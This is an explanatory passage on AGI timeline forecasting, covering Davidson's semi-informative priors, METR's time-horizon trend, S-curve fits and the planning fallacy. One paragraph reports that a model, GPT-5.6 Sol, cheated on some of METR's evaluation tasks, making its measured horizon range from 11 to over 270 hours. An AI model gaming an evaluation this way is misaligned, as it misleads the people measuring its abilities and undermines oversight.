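Of Davidson's four reference classes, the one he trusted most consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. The framework allows for unforeseen obstacles because these completion times include the delays such obstacles caused. The list leaves out projects that failed, so Davidson adjusted for them. His cautious reading gives AGI a 25% chance within the first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a 1/300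 chance in the first year. His optimistic reading gives it a 50% chance within the first 50 years, or 1/50 in the first year.

The second class is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counted only two such changes, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumed they are more likely in years of faster technical progress, which gave an upper limit of 1/130. The third class, other ambitious technologies under development in 2020, gave an upper limit of about 1/100, since a higher value would imply more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The last class, famous mathematical conjectures, had the best data and gave about 1/170, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He described all four arguments as fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

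### Virtual successes and the starting date

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures change the forecast. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. With one virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson thought the fall to 1/600 much too large and the fall to 1/105 too small. He preferred between a half and one virtual success, mostly because the results seemed reasonable to him.

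The calculation also needs a start date. Davidson mainly used 1956, but also considered 2000, roughly when people could first afford as much computing power as the human brain has, by some estimates. The following table applies both dates to the ten years from December 2026, treating each year as one attempt and assuming one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance within ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within ten years from now, counting from 1956 | Chance within ten years from now, counting from 2000 |
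|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule, as it did under Lindy's law, but hardly at all once the first-trial probability is low. Even a much earlier date changes the result only modestly if early years are given less weight. People have arguably tried to automate work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then equally would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But ancient societies made little technical progress in a year. When Davidson weighted the years by technical progress, economic growth or population, the period before 1956 was equivalent to about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 was then about 3%, compared with 4.2%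 when counting from 1956.

### Counting effort or computation instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if the field is growing. Davidson's second definition of an attempt is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Under this definition, a field whose workforce grows at a steady percentage rate makes the same number of attempts every year, and a faster-growing field makes more. Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same forecast as before. His preferred source suggested that AI research was growing at about 11% a year.

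At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 70 failures become about 174, which lowers the forecast, but the next ten years become about 25, which raises it by more. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ten-year chance rises from 2.6% to 5.0%.

The third definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computation with research, Davidson used an analysis by OpenAI, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in the largest training run counts as about 11 ordinary years.

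Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computation. Faster growth explains only part of the last figure. With a 1956 start and the exchange rate above, the estimate was about 10%. It reached 15% mostly because he gave half the weight to versions that began counting much later, when computing had reached the scale of a human brain.

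### The results in 2021, and what has happened since

Davidson combined the three definitions, giving them equal initial weight and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight towards whichever of these had given failure up to 2020 a higher probability. His central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). The probability rises slowly after 2036 because Davidson assumed spending on computation would stop growing and the research workforce would grow at the ordinary rate. Karnofsky soon used the central estimates in an argument about the burden of proof.

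Laplace's rule gives odd results if the forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible. Suppose the forecaster initially gives impossibility a 20% chance. Under Laplace's rule, 70 failures in a row are so unlikely if AGI is possible that the chance of impossibility rises to 95%, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls to 0.7%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead, those figures are 24% and 2.0%. Laplace's rule gives a higher chance of success on the first trial but a lower forecast after 70 failures, which is another reason to distrust it.

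Davidson concluded that past failure is a reason to doubt very short timelines but cannot justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have thought from the outset that AGI would be extremely hard to build, or be relying on evidence outside the framework.

He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by 2025, so 4.6% is the closest to a current result, but it still uses his 2021 assumptions about growth. For computation, he assumed growth of between about 1.6 times a year, if the largest training run cost $100 million by 2036, and about 2.5 times a year, if it cost $100 billion.

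Growth has probably been faster than Davidson assumed in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data for 2020 to 2025 from the research organisation Epoch AI. Crox found that Davidson had underestimated the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional computation. The review examined a later model of Davidson's, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2021 assumptions. Research effort has also become harder to count, because a headcount leaves out the work that AI now does at companies such as Anthropic.

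Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the framework with post-2020 data. Modellers have mostly moved to other methods. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's own later model estimates how much effective compute AGI would need and how much AI would speed up the research along the way.

A rough calculation suggests that faster growth would not greatly change the result. Suppose the largest training run has grown a thousandfold since GPT-3, the largest of 2020, and will grow a thousandfold again over the next ten years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and trials starting in 1956, the ten-year chance is about 6%. The first thousandfold increase counts as 33 more years of failure, and the second as 33 more years of attempts. The framework depends only on how much computation people used, not on what they achieved with it.

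### Whether research is a series of separate attempts

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, calls the assumption of a constant chance of success somewhat dubious. Commenters on the LessWrong version argued about it at length. One called the model worthless, because the earliest attempts at any particular invention have practically no chance and success becomes almost inevitable once people have met the prerequisites. The commenter concluded that there is no clear first attempt, and that the first attempt's chance of success is no guide to the chances of later ones.

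Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for a light bulb filament. Carbonised cotton would have worked if he had tried it first, so each material was like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that Edison's search came at the end of a much longer effort. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light, and by Edison's time the first patent for an incandescent bulb was about 40 years old.

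The example shows that a constant chance of success can describe the final search fairly well, but only someone who knows that the final search has begun can use it. If AI entered the final search in 2019, there have been seven relevant failures, and Laplace's rule gives a 56% chance of AGI within ten years. If the final search has not begun, even 2.6% may be too high. Counting failures does not show which case is true.

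Davidson replies that a more realistic model gives similar answers. He tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The chance of success then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He adjusted these versions to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as the simple model. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which the steps had to come in order behaved similarly.

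These versions agree with the simple one because they assume no knowledge of how many steps remain, so there might be only one left. When Davidson specified the number and applied plain Laplace to each remaining step, the chance by 2036 fell from 20% with one step to 4% with two and 0.8% with three. He considered it aggressive to assume that the steps are independent, since success at one usually makes the others look easier. Still, the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on what remains to be done, which the imagined person in isolation is assumed not to know.

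Laplace's rule treats attempts as independent, but a commenter in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that technology presumably improves over time, making AGI more likely. A failed attempt can leave behind better methods or a system that already does part of the task. Yet the framework counts 2026, when an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, as the same kind of failure as any year in the 1970s.

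Davidson deliberately left out partial success because he wanted a starting point to adjust using other evidence. In 2021 he thought the state of AI should lower the forecast for the next few years, since systems were then far from AGI. The same kind of evidence could now raise it. How much it should raise the forecast depends on how quickly AI has been improving and how far it still is from AGI, which a count of failures doesn't show.

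## Extending the curve through obstacles nobody foresaw

Another common default relies mainly on the rate of progress, which a count of failures leaves out. A forecaster measures how fast AI has improved and extends the curve at that rate until it reaches the level of interest. This rule estimates where a trend will be on a given date, whereas Lindy's law uses the trend's age to estimate how long it will last.

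The rule makes no separate allowance for unforeseen obstacles. Researchers ran into such obstacles throughout the measured period, and the curve shows how fast they progressed anyway. If the coming years bring obstacles of about the same size and frequency, the past rate already includes the right amount of delay.

### How METR measures the trend

People who apply this rule to AI mostly use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs:

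P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The number *β* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against reading the horizon as a share of all jobs. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people timed on them know as little about the project as a new employee would. Success rates also vary among tasks near a model's horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

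METR first published the trend in March 2025, when horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same doubling time, 196 days, for the whole period. Recent growth was faster, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025.

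The measurements became less reliable as the models improved. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take them. By May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

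In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update shows recent models such as GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

The slope is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates, which helps the rule. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people,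 a possible bias that remains untested.

### What the extended curve predicts

The following table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and extends it at each of the four rates. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Growth per year | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 3.6-fold | late 2029 | autumn 2031 |
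| 131 days | 2023 to 2025 | 6.9-fold | late 2028 | early 2030 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10-fold | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| 89 days | 2024 to 2025 | 17-fold | spring 2028 | early 2029 |

All the dates fall within about four years of each other. Requiring a horizon ten times as long for AGI delays the expected date by only a year at the November rate, and by less than two years at the slowest rate. Because the exponential is so steep, most disagreements about the required horizon matter little. If the rule is badly wrong, it is probably because the curve bends or measures the wrong thing.

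Over its short record, the rule has mostly predicted too little progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run growth rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The working-week horizon reported in November is close to her 80th percentile.

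### What a doubling means

A straight line on METR's chart means steady progress only if each doubling of the horizon is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

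Models passed through that easy stretch after GPT-4, so it may account for some of the faster growth since 2023, but it cannot account for all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every three and a half months, in a range of task lengths where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

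Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI capability has no scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement, as a degree is for temperature. Without such a scale, Lewis argues, one cannot say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, because a bend in a chart, or the lack of one, may come from the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a recent example, in which OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend while two indices of capability do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

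A forecaster who wants a date for AGI needs some link between the horizon and real work, though the scale need not be perfect. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates derived from METR's data with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If both the METR-based and OpenAI horizons were growing at the November rate, the 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

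METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters cannot learn when models will improve at such work by extending the curve for tasks that a computer can check.

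### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

An S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially double every year. One has no ceiling, another has a ceiling of 1,000, and the last a ceiling of 100.

| Years elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
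| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four years, the first two quantities differ by about 1%, and the lowest is only 13% below the highest. If each measurement can be off by 20%, a forecaster can't tell them apart. Six years later, the largest is 11 times the smallest. METR's measurements are much less precise than this. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR gives this imprecision as a reason not to fit S-curves to its data, because small changes in the early points produce very different ceilings.

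The example is an equally good argument against being sure that there is no ceiling nearby. Data from the first four years fit a ceiling of 1,000 as well as they fit no ceiling, so a close fit to an exponential is not evidence that the exponential will continue. METR's original line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, and it would have explained nearly as much if growth had been about to slow.

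### The Wharton forecast of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data on the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. With a single S-curve, the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had claimed that any such point lay far in the future.

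An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes on the tasks METR was then using, so the fit implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on those tasks in December, two months before the paper appeared. That estimate was uncertain, with an interval starting at 110 minutes, but it was evidence against the curve before the paper was even published.

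The fitted curve bends partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for early and late models. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes, as for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours. The last few models therefore have the most influence on the fit, and their horizons happened to rise in almost a straight line through 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair because METR's line was not meant to minimise that error.

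Ge and colleagues' main model treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In this model, the underlying language models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after reasoning arrived, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, an old source of progress was running out as a new one took over, and the combination only looked like a single exponential. The reasoning component could at most double after June 2026, so growth beyond that would need another breakthrough. They left open whether to expect one.

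Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame". A chart described in Astral Codex Ten shows that the next AI model released after the analysis landed above the paper's curve. That result is fair evidence against the early plateau but not against the two-part model, whose forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. An AI model released in the spring that beat both forecasts could not show which was better. The readings since July are the real test, and a time horizon of a working week that still doubles every 3.6 months does not look like a plateau. The comparison is not exact, because METR changed its tasks in between.

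Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, so the failure of their curve does not refute their point. One commenter in a related online debate has bet Kokotajlo $250 that horizons will grow much more slowly than exponentially. The commenter based this view on reasons specific to AI, not on a fitted S-curve, so a bend in the trend next year would support those reasons without vindicating the Wharton method.

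### Whether new drivers replace exhausted ones

Lizka Vaintrob defended a version of the rule in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the pattern she describes, some people point to a rising curve and others reply that whatever drives it has a limit. The second group is often right about the driver. Chipmakers run out of room for smaller transistors, or AI companies run short of good text to train on. But then something new replaces the old driver, and the quantity people cared about keeps rising roughly in line with the naive forecast.

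Her explanation is that people can usually identify only some of the causes of a trend. A broader force, such as the money to be made from better AI, drives the visible causes and pushes people to look for replacements for them. The engineer Eric Drexler similarly argues that people give obstacles too much weight, because an obstacle is concrete and easy to describe, while the ways around it may not have been invented yet. If progress tends to bypass obstacles instead of overcoming them, a long list of unsolved problems is a poor guide to the delay they will cause.

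Ge and colleagues extend their two-part model from Wharton to any number of S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that with a fixed number of curves, growth slows in steps as each one flattens. With three, growth starts at three times the rate of a single curve, falls to twice the single-curve rate when the first flattens, then to the single-curve rate, and finally stops. For the exponential to continue, as this argument requires, new curves must keep arriving about as fast as old ones run out.

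Critics of Vaintrob's argument asked why new developments should arrive at exactly the right time. A history of stacked S-curves can include long flat stretches, and one critic pointed to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. Vaintrob replied that she did not expect an exact exponential. She claimed only that people who focus on particular drivers tend to overestimate the delay, and that forecasters should give some weight to simply extending the curve.

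Gregory Lewis argued that nearly everything is eventually an S-curve, because exponential growth reaches physical limits surprisingly soon. A population of 1,000 people growing at 0.9% a year would equal the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. Practical limits usually arrive much earlier, since a company cannot sell more than the world can buy. Lewis accepted that it is extremely hard to tell in advance when the curve will bend and growth will slow. He guessed that the best general prior weakly favours an early bend, though with many exceptions, and that specific knowledge of the process should usually outweigh this prior.

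The atoms show that a ceiling exists but not that it is close. For AI, what matters is whether the trend slows before AGI, and Vaintrob explicitly sets aside limits that would apply only after AI had changed everything people care about. A horizon of one working year is between five and six doublings beyond a horizon of 40 hours, and horizons have doubled more than nine times since GPT-4. A weak preference for predicting an early slowdown could matter over five or six doublings, but it could not justify confidence that the trend will stop before then.

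Both sides can treat the exponential as an approximation. Engineers treat the force in a spring as proportional to how far it is stretched, which works well for small distances even if nobody knows where the spring will break. A forecaster can use an exponential in the same way for the next few doublings. But a forecast of AGI may require more doublings than the approximation holds for, and the past curve does not show where it fails.

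### The record of extended trends

Vaintrob says that extending the curve has worked well, and another participant in the debate asked what class of trends this applies to. People tend to choose examples that support the point they want to make.

Alexander's other two prizes went to forecasters who expected a trend to level off sooner than it did. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in certain countries would level off, but they kept falling. They may have levelled off in South Korea in 2025, but not in Colombia or Chile. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but the growth continued. In both cases, simply extending the trend would have given more accurate forecasts than the expert institutions did for years.

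There are just as many examples of trends that didn't continue. Someone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the following decade. World population grew roughly exponentially for a long time, but its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and growth since then has been closer to linear, at about a billion people every 12 years. The airspeed record, perhaps the most instructive case, followed Vaintrob's pattern through several types of engine. It stopped when the broader force behind those advances ran out and nobody would pay for the next engine, even though higher speeds were physically possible.

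Checking every forecast for many technologies is a better test than collecting memorable successes or failures, which cannot give a success rate. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), with historical data on 53 technologies. They extended each technology's trend from earlier dates, using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their model treats each year's proportional change as a steady rate plus a random shock, and it predicted the size of the errors well.

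In the simplest version of such a model, where the shocks are independent, the variance of a forecast *t* years ahead is

*s*² (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Here *s* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of years used to estimate the trend. The *t*²/*m* term appears because the past rate is uncertain, and an error in the rate builds up every year. For AI, *m* is about seven. If a typical shock is one doubling of the horizon, the standard error three years ahead is about two doublings, or a factor of four. At the November rate, that is only slightly more than seven months of growth.

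A forecaster can extend the curve, allow for the forecast errors seen with ordinary technologies, and still get a narrow range of dates. Whether the range should be this narrow depends on whether the underlying rate of progress stays the same. The model allows for good and bad years but not for a permanent change in that rate. Its evidence also comes from technologies with long data records, which people are more likely to keep when a technology continues to improve.

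The AI winters test the original claim that past obstacles are already in the curve. By the usual dating, they lasted from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, or 19 of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop. METR's data begin in 2019, after both winters. If long stalls begin at random about once every 35 years, the chance that none begins in a given seven-year period is 82%. A smooth curve since 2019 is therefore likely whether or not such stalls still happen. On the same assumption, the chance that another begins within five years is 13%.

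But it is not clear that AI capabilities stalled during the winters. One participant pointed out that the winters are hard to see in a graph of computer chess performance, which kept improving while funding for AI did not. By that measure, the curve continued through the obstacles. METR's time-horizon measure cannot settle the question, because there is no series for the 1970s and programs from that period would probably all score close to zero.

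### Slower growth in computing power

The hardest test of the rule is an obstacle that people can already see. Wiblin's account of the chip supply suggests that by 2030 AI companies will find it much harder to keep increasing their computing power at the current pace. If that growth slows between 2028 and 2030, anyone who extends the curve is assuming that another driver of progress will make up the difference.

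How much the curve should bend depends on how much past progress came from computing power. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. If better methods account for most of the progress, slower growth in computing power would slow only the smaller part of it.

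As a rough calculation, suppose the computing power used for AI has been growing fourfold a year, or two doublings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms add about a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, or 2.6 doublings, so effective computing power doubles about 4.6 times a year. If growth in actual computing power fell to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the total would fall to 3.2 doublings. If the time horizon's growth rate fell in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 5.2.

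Algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate, though. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If slower growth in computing power also halved the rate of algorithmic progress, effective computing power would double only 1.9 times a year and the horizon would double every 8.8 months. Kaplan's observation about the source of past gains is not enough to show which case will hold, because the better algorithms may have depended on a growing number of experiments.

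AI itself could be the replacement driver. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used unusual access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this driver is strong enough to offset a shortage of chips.

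The recent rate may also have been temporarily high. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, initially used a small share of AI companies' computing power, so the companies could expand it much faster than their total computing power. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. For this reason, some forecasters expected horizons to grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days that METR found for 2024 and 2025, but the change of tasks could explain the difference.

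The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Suppose the more severe slowdown, in which algorithmic progress also slows, begins at the end of 2028. At the November rate, horizons would have passed two working years by then, and the slowdown would delay a horizon of ten working years by about a year, to mid-2030. At the 196-day rate, horizons would have reached only about four months of work, and the slowdown would delay the ten-year horizon from 2031 to 2035.

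## Expecting more hidden obstacles than anyone has listed

Many people who expect AGI late think a forecast needs a separate allowance for unforeseen obstacles, which extending the curve does not provide. Research keeps running into difficulties that nobody named beforehand. These people expect it to run into more, so they distrust any date based on the known problems alone. Expecting hidden obstacles moves a forecast later, but it does not determine by how much.

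### How late plans run

Much of the evidence comes from ordinary work. The "planning fallacy" is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than 30% finished by the date they had given. They also predicted when they would finish if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could", and more than half missed that date too. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

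The same paper describes some much larger projects. The table compares their delays with those of the students.

| Project | Predicted time | Actual time | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student theses (time remaining) | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 |
| Canada's transcontinental railway, from 1871 | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
| Sydney Opera House, from 1957 | 6 years | 16 years | 2.7 |
| Roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium, from 1969 | 7 years | 20 years | 2.9 |

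Costs can overrun even further. The first estimate for the opera house was $7 million, but a scaled-down version cost $102 million. The builders of the Channel Tunnel predicted a cost of £4.9 billion, but shortly before it opened, the expected cost was at least £10 billion.

Someone who planned a five-year route to AGI and corrected it by these ratios would expect it to take seven to 14 years. But people remember the opera house and the stadium because they went so badly, so the larger ratios are probably not typical. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a sounder method, which Bent Flyvbjerg applied to project costs. He compared predicted with actual costs in a large sample, which shows how far a new project of the same class is likely to overrun. Nobody can do this for AGI, because no project to build it has finished.

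Allowing for delay also improves accuracy less than one might hope. The students' worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, much closer to the truth than their best guesses. Yet the average error, counting early and late alike, was 23.2 days for the worst-case predictions and 22.6 for the best guesses. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by making students connect their past delays to the current assignment, but the errors again did not shrink. The extra time corrected the average prediction but didn't help identify which students would be late.

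Forecasters can also add too much time for hidden obstacles, as outside observers did in the last of the 1994 experiments. Students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Other students, who had read about them, predicted 8.5 days. These observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems, but they overshot by slightly more than the students had undershot. They were less optimistic but no more accurate, whereas *Planning Fallacy*, an essay that recommends asking experienced outsiders, describes them as often "much less optimistic and much more accurate" than the planners.

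The correction suits some AI forecasts better than others. Someone who lists the remaining steps to AGI and estimates the time for each will leave out steps they haven't foreseen, as the students did. But a measured trend already includes past delays, so a forecaster who extends one and then adds the usual overrun counts those delays twice.

### The optimism of the 1960s

AI has its own history of missed dates. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced many old predictions to their original sources and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent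 machine" in about 1994, 16 years later than his first date. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Muehlhauser read the predictions in context, though, and found that people commonly exaggerate this hype. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable within 20 years of "any work that a man can do". The same passage lists kinds of work in which people would keep an advantage, including some problem solving and face-to-face service. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected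 adult human-level AI within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years, and so far that group has been right.

The history of AI contains one clear period in which leading experts expected AGI much too soon, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Most AI researchers had become cautious by the mid-1970s. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against overselling them. One search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

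People at the time also foresaw some of the obstacles. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would fall short, and Muehlhauser judges his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple function of its own, which is a fair description of a modern neural network. An optimist of the 1960s could have improved a forecast by taking these objections seriously, without adding time for unforeseen obstacles.

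More recent forecasts have not been consistently too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared experts' predictions of AI milestones with what happened and found six too early and six too late. According to Planned Obsolescence, the speed at which language models improved in 2022 and 2023 then surprised most experts. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a forecasting tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other measures. Forecasters have sometimes overestimated benchmark progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best score at the end of the year was about 80%. If hidden obstacles regularly outweighed hidden shortcuts, these forecasts should mostly have been too early.

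### Why there might be more to discover

A general record of delays is no reason to think that AGI in particular needs anything new. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tries to give such a reason. Both worry about the dangers of advanced AI, but Demski initially gave a 50 to 60% chance that AI able to do almost anything better than people would arrive by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave about 1%.

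The argument assumes that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, in which a genetic change could succeed or fail by its effect on an organism's entire life. AI developers mostly train systems on short tasks with clear scores. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects them to find the ideas that help with such tasks and miss others, which would produce systems with lopsided abilities. Demski agrees that AGI needs some further ideas but thinks they are much easier to find.

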